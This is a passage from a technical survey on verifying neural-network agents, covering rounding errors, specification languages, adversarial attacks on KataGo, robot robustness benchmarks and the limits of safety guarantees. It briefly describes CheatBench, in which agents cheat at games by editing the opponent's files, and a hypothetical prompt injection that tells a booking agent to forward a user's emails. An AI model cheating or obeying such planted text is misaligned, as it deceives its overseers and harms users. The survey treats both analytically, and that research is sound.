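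For most decisions these differences are too small to matter. In the earlier two-neuron example, the policy turns at ε = 0.7 with a margin of at least 0.1, which is hundreds of thousands of times larger than a typical rounding error. The risk is greatest when someone looks for the largest ε that a verifier will certify, because the margin there is often close to zero and a tiny error can reverse the decision.

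Some tools account for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but their 2026 competition entry ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Verifying the code that runs the network would cover every detail of the computation, but general software verifiers struggle with the size of neural network code. Converting the network to whole-number arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of additions, but it requires different verification methods because the mainstream tools assume real numbers.

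Rounding also complicated the competition's scoring. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the 2025 results twice. The main track had 62 incorrect results with no tolerance and 495 with a tolerance of 0.000001. The number rose because the tolerance accepted counterexamples that fell just short of violating a property, and these contradicted claimed proofs. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495.

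Allowing a tolerance can make two tools disagree about the same property. Suppose a margin must stay above zero and its true minimum is 0.0000005. One tool can correctly prove this, while another reports a violation that exists only within the tolerance. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to meet the stated conditions exactly. The organisers run that input through a fixed version of the standard software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but no other tool loses any.

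Two tools can give contradictory answers under this rule and both earn points. One benchmark in a secondary track has 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and refuted the other 16, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each refuted 17. At least one instance must therefore count as both proved and refuted, but none of the three tools lost points, probably because of the tolerance.

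### Network inputs and physical quantities

Engineers state requirements in metres or degrees, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers. A verifier can correctly prove a property of those numbers that does not match the engineers' requirement. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting the two and illustrates it with a small car.

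The car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each step the wind may change by up to 1 metre per step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line may be off by 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. The requirement on the network is

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25

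This is enough to keep the car on the road forever. If the wind stays the same, the next position is twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus c. The two sensor errors can shift that result by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and a change in the wind can shift it by up to 1 metre more. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the same argument applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks.

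The network does not receive x and y in metres, however. The software first converts them to a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8, which lie between 0 and 1 for readings of up to 4 metres either way. In those terms, the verifier has to prove

|c + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25 whenever a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625

Someone who copied the original limits of ±3.25 without converting them would mostly check inputs that the network never receives. The same mistake can happen with a perturbation budget, since an ε of 0.01 on the rescaled inputs is 0.08 metres on the road.

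Vehicle is a specification language that does the conversion automatically. The engineer writes the requirement in metres and defines the rescaling once. Vehicle then translates the requirement into a training objective, a query for a verifier, and a statement that Agda can use in the proof about the whole car. It also checks types, so it rejects, for example, a specification that refers to the third input of a two-input network.

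CAISAR, another specification language, can send one specification to many verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle connects to far fewer tools, but that CAISAR cannot express array sizes in its types. They compared eight existing tools on five features, including precise semantics, proof certificates and support for rescaled inputs. No tool had all five, and some leading verifiers had none.

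VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, has improved more quickly. The first version had no formally defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. Users also had to negate each requirement by hand, and a one-line robustness property could fill a couple of thousand lines. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, and can express properties that compare several networks. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track came in the new format, and the tools could read most of them.

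These languages catch mistakes in translating a requirement, but engineers still have to check that 0.25 metres is the sensor's true maximum error and that the car's software rescales the readings exactly as the specification assumes.

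## What the proofs say about large agents

The controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition have at most a thousand neurons. The Cart-Pole proof, which covers 500 decisions, was among the hardest. Large agents are far bigger than these controllers and also work differently. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, examines thousands of positions before each move. ABot-M0, a robot policy that *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates, works from camera images and written instructions. *CheatBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that can open files and use software tools while playing a board game.

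| System | Size | What it receives | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot policy | 32 hidden neurons | 9 numbers | Checks cover up to 12 decisions |
| Competition controllers | Up to 1,000 neurons | Usually a dozen numbers or fewer | Up to 500 decisions |
| KataGo in 2022 | About 47 million weights | A 19-by-19 board and the recent moves | Often more than 100 moves of its own |
| ABot-M0 | A language model with 4 billion parameters | Images and an instruction | One manipulation task |
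| CheatBench agents | Varies | Text, files and the results of tool calls | Up to an hour, with six resets |

Of these tasks, Go is the most similar to those that verifiers handle, because its rules are exact and both players see the whole board. It is also the task in which researchers have most thoroughly attacked a large agent.

### An opponent that beat a superhuman program

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Each position the search examines counts as one visit. With 64 visits per move, KataGo already plays better than any human.

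Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. It learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker began with random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead.

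One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game. KataGo seemed to own most of the board, but under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few stray enemy stones cancelled that territory. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

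They then trained an attacker against the patched version and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human would prevent this by capturing the small group first. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

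This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers that share to 10%.

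Human amateurs beat the attacker, yet without further training it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks the ring itself causes the error. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, he points out that KataGo solves similar problems without a large ring but consistently fails those with one. Such rings are rare in self-play, so the network has few examples to learn from.

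### Defences that held until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions with such rings, at first in 0.08% of its self-play games. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. For another, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games against the latest attacker. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the error came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. In this table, the attacker's cost is a percentage of the computing used to train the program it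 attacks:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's cost | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, one year of ring positions | 512 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, one year of ring positions | 4,096 | New cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, 1.4 years of ring positions | 4,096 | New cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, 1.4 years of ring positions | 65,536 | New cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Final attacker of the series | 26% | 59% |
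| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Final attacker of the series | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Newly trained cyclic | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly offers two stones as if it could then capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

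The transformer's 467% is weak evidence that the defence worked, because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training and the figure includes the compute used to train the original attacker. Retraining that attacker for the new target took about 409 GPU-days. Since a cyclic attack also beat the transformer, convolutional networks can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability.

The nine rounds of training made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defended program played worse in ordinary games, losing 66% of them to the original KataGo. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited how many the defender could learn from.

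*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this lowered the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The result measures resistance to a known attack, and Tseng and colleagues found such resistance easy to achieve. KataGo has since released its own transformer network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but ordinary positions cannot show how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

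### Why a limit on perturbations would not have excluded the attack

A robustness certificate covers observations close to the true one. KataGo's observations of the board were exact, and the attacker influenced the game only through its own moves, which determined the positions KataGo faced next. KataGo could therefore have had a perfect certificate for every ε and still have lost.

The usual norms also make little sense on a Go board. The network receives the stones as zeros and ones, such as a 1 for each point with a black stone. An ℓ∞ ball around a position therefore contains no other real position if its radius ε is below 1, and all of them if ε is 1. Limiting the number of changed points would be more natural, and changing a single point gives only 722 alternatives, few enough to test one by one. But one stone can decide whether a whole group survives, so the best move often should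 change.

Another team attacked KataGo by adding two stones that barely affected who was winning. This made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could force moves on KataGo would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

A proof that rules out the cyclic attack would have to show that KataGo wins, or at least avoids some class of blunders, against every legal sequence of replies. The attacker won every game against the original KataGo without search, so even a verifier of unlimited speed could not have produced a useful proof of winning and would only have found the losing games sooner.

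Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness without an ε. A program is human-robust if it never makes a losing blunder that a competent human would avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats it at a given rate. Its inference-compute robustness is how quickly it overcomes an attack when it gets more computing time to choose its moves.

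Experiments can only put an upper limit on training-compute robustness. The May 2024 version of KataGo lost 75% of games to an attacker trained with 9% as much compute, so the least compute needed to train such an attacker is at most 9% of KataGo's, and it could be far lower. A lower limit would require a proof about every possible way of training an opponent, and nobody knows how to construct such a proof.

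### Robots in changed scenes

Robot policies built on vision-language models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output movements. Many learn by imitating demonstrations rather than through reinforcement learning, but the training method makes no difference to verification.

A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven features of those tasks: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. According to *DIVA* (2026), there are 10,030 variants, each run once, and policies train only on the unaltered scenes.

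*RoboSeed* gives results for ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents w²VLA, in which a planner interprets the instruction and a separate network moves the arm. The table gives their success rates:

| Policy | Unaltered scenes | All variants | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Instruction reworded |
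|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| w²VLA | 88.6% | About 70% | 9.8% | – | – |

Each kind of change has more than a thousand variants, so chance alone would shift these rates by at most about three percentage points. The differences between policies are much larger. Of the changes in the table, ABot-M0 has the most trouble with a new starting pose, which hardly affects ΔWAM. Both do poorly when the camera moves. Changes in lighting and background have little effect on ABot-M0, which still succeeds about 95% and 94% of the time, respectively.

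Moving a camera, like sensor noise, changes the robot's observation but not the robot or its surroundings. But it can change almost every pixel by a large amount. According to *LIBERO-Plus*, policies then misjudge where objects are. An ε large enough to include the new image would also include images of completely different scenes, in which the robot should move differently.

A specification could instead describe the camera's position directly, such as by requiring success at every angle within ten degrees of the original. This would need a model of how the image depends on the angle. The policies in the table might also fail such a specification. ABot-M0 fails on about a third of the camera variants, so it does not meet a requirement to succeed on all of them, and a better verifier could only confirm that.

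Because the variants are not a random sample of real kitchens or workshops, an 80% success rate on them is not an estimate of how often the robot would succeed in someone's home.

### Certifying a single answer

Randomised smoothing is one of the few certification methods that work regardless of the network's size, because it only requires running the network many times on noisy inputs. However, a large model answers in free text, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a classifier to sort the answers, for example into a fixed list of commands for a service robot or into harmful and harmless, so that they can certify that the class stays the same.

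Suppose that 99% of the noisy copies of an image lead to the command "stop", and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The smoothing formula for two classes then gives a radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by 0.0015, which is less than half of one grey level and far less than the change caused by moving the camera.

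The guarantee also depends on the classifier's error rate. If the classifier may be wrong up to 5% of the time, an observed share of 99% only ensures a true share of at least 94%, and the radius falls to about 0.39. Seferis and colleagues derive how the radius depends on the number of samples when the classifier's error has a known limit. They find that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough with little loss, which helps when a model is slow to run. They also tested the approach against recent "jailbreak" attacks, which try to get a model to produce harmful answers.

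Each certificate covers a policy's output for one input. A robot that makes 500 decisions needs 500 certificates, and if each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the guaranteed confidence in the whole set is only 50%. Return bounds like those Wu, Li and colleagues proved for small agents cover whole runs but are very loose over 500 steps.

### Memory, attention and several agents

The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists three features of large agents as unsolved problems for verification: memory, attention and interaction with other agents.

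For a policy with memory, the main difficulty is determining which memory states can arise. Suppose a robot has two memory cells. One holds the last reading on its left, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the other holds 1 minus that reading. The robot drives forward only if the two cells add up to more than 1.5. They always add up to 1, so it never drives forward. An analysis that tracks a separate range for each cell allows both to be 1 and raises a false alarm that the robot could drive forward.

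One approach is to divide the memory into a finite number of states and check them all, but 64 memory cells with ten levels each have 10⁶⁴ combinations. Another is to track the memory through the closed loop, which requires a model of the environment. Even if a tool could instantly determine which memory states are possible, finding all the unsafe ones would be #P-hard.

Transformers usually have no memory cells and instead process the whole history at each step, using attention to weight each earlier item. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input to get each score, then turns the scores into weights with exponentials. Bounds on such products can easily be too wide. For example, if both quantities equal the same unknown x between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but bounding each quantity separately gives a range of −1 to 1. The number of scores also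 grows with the square of the history's length, so an agent with 100,000 words or word fragments in its history can have up to ten billion scores in each attention unit.

The bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN supports recurrent networks and transformers, according to Ladner and colleagues. But even the tiny transformers in the 2026 competition were often too hard for it.

Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. Five robots with 1,000 states each have 10¹⁵ joint states and, if each robot has three actions, 243 joint actions at every step. Checking cooperating agents one at a time avoids this growth, but Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that competing agents need a different definition of the problem, which accounts for opponents that plan. For example, KataGo lost to specially trained opponents, and no inspection of its moves against ordinary opponents would have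 revealed that weakness.

### Three separate obstacles

A proof about an agent's behaviour over time needs enough computing, a model of the environment and a specification. Large agents lack different ones.

The rules of Go supply an exact model, and "win the game" is an exact requirement, so verification is infeasible only because of the computation involved. KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks of two layers with 256 channels, so one evaluation on a full board produces about 7.4 million neuron values, compared with at most a thousand in the competition controllers. At 4,096 visits per move, a game in which KataGo makes 125 moves takes up to half a million evaluations. A verifier that chained copies of the network would have to include all of these evaluations for every possible series of replies.

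Chess provides a simpler test because the only requirement is that the model never plays an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies models trained to continue sequences of chess moves. One of its attackers picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another uses a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal representation of the board, and picks the move that makes this representation least accurate. Both choose greedily, one move at a time, so they try only a few of the possible games. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten moves.

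For a household robot, the model of the environment is missing as well. LIBERO's simulator can run a scene, but nobody has shown how closely it matches a real kitchen. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable surroundings and black-box components among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. One of its cases is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes with sonar, in currents its designers can only partly describe. Engineers have verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the sonar. They account for uncertainty about the surroundings by computing reachable sets while the vehicle operates.

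Language-model agents often lack a specification too. In *CheatBench*, agents have to win chess or Go games from favourable positions, with KataGo as the opponent in Go. They can't run shell commands, browse the web or delegate to other agents, but they can edit the files that run the game and the opponent. An agent that wins by rewriting the opponent's files has met the requirement "win the game". The benchmark therefore counts edits to those files, requests to the opponent for move suggestions, and attempts to get help from another engine as cheating. A program can check for a write to a particular file, but a person or another model has to judge whether a message is a request for help.

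Text planted to mislead an agent raises all three problems. Suppose an agent looking for a hotel opens a web page that tells it to forward the user's emails to a stranger. There is no original page from which to measure an ε, and replacing one word of an instruction can reverse its meaning. As in Go, the attacker acts through the environment by permitted means. A specification would have to separate text the agent should treat as information from text it should obey, and a model of the environment would have to include everything strangers might write.

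### Can guarantees reach such agents?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with proofs of this kind. The scheme combines a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. This has the same structure as closed-loop verification of a cart or an aircraft, but the world model may have to cover people, institutions and the internet.

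Critics such as Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accept that proofs are possible in principle but doubt that anyone can supply the other two parts. Smaller systems provide some support for this view. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the simulated car did not brake as the proof assumed. The developers of the aircraft networks rejected one requirement only after a verifier had refuted it. Engineers who can misjudge how a car brakes or what advice suits a distant aircraft will make worse mistakes when they model a city or define harm.

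A model does not have to be exact if it includes a limit on its error, as the cart model did with its unknown push. Engineers can measure that limit for a cart, but for a model of how strangers behave on the internet, any accurate limit would probably be so wide that almost no useful agent could satisfy the specification.

Supporters can also point to Vibecheck as a sign that verifiers are becoming easy to build, which would let researchers put more effort into models and specifications. But this does not answer Dickson's objection, which is about those two parts.

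The dispute is easier to settle for narrow tasks. Researchers already have a usable model, specification and proof for a car following another in one lane. No one has produced all three for a household robot or a language-model agent with open-ended tasks. For those systems, the evidence so far supports the critics, though it doesn't show that such a guarantee is impossible.

### Verifying a checker around the agent

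A more modest approach, used in the highway shield, is to prove properties of the component that checks the large model's actions and leave the model itself unverified.

Farrell and colleagues describe other systems built along these lines. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a spacecraft that must grasp a piece of debris, such as avoiding collisions and making contact at the right place. They checked the design with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added monitors that check the system as it runs. The monitors detected faults that the engineers introduced on purpose. Some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware. In a simulated warehouse, another monitor checks the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker, regardless of how the robot plans its movements.

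For a language-model agent, the equivalent is a permission rule in ordinary software. If the operating system blocks the agent from writing to the opponent's files, no text can make the agent change them directly. Engineers can verify such a rule without analysing the model, but they still have to find every other way the agent could change the files, such as through another program that is allowed to edit them.

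The Go experiments also show that one such rule may cover little. The ban on early passing stopped the attack it was written for in all 1,000 games, but the next attacker won without needing KataGo to pass. KataGo's moves in those losses were all legal, so a checker that tested only whether each move was legal would have approved them. To prevent the losses, the checker would have had to detect that the ring was in danger, which KataGo usually failed to do until it was too late.
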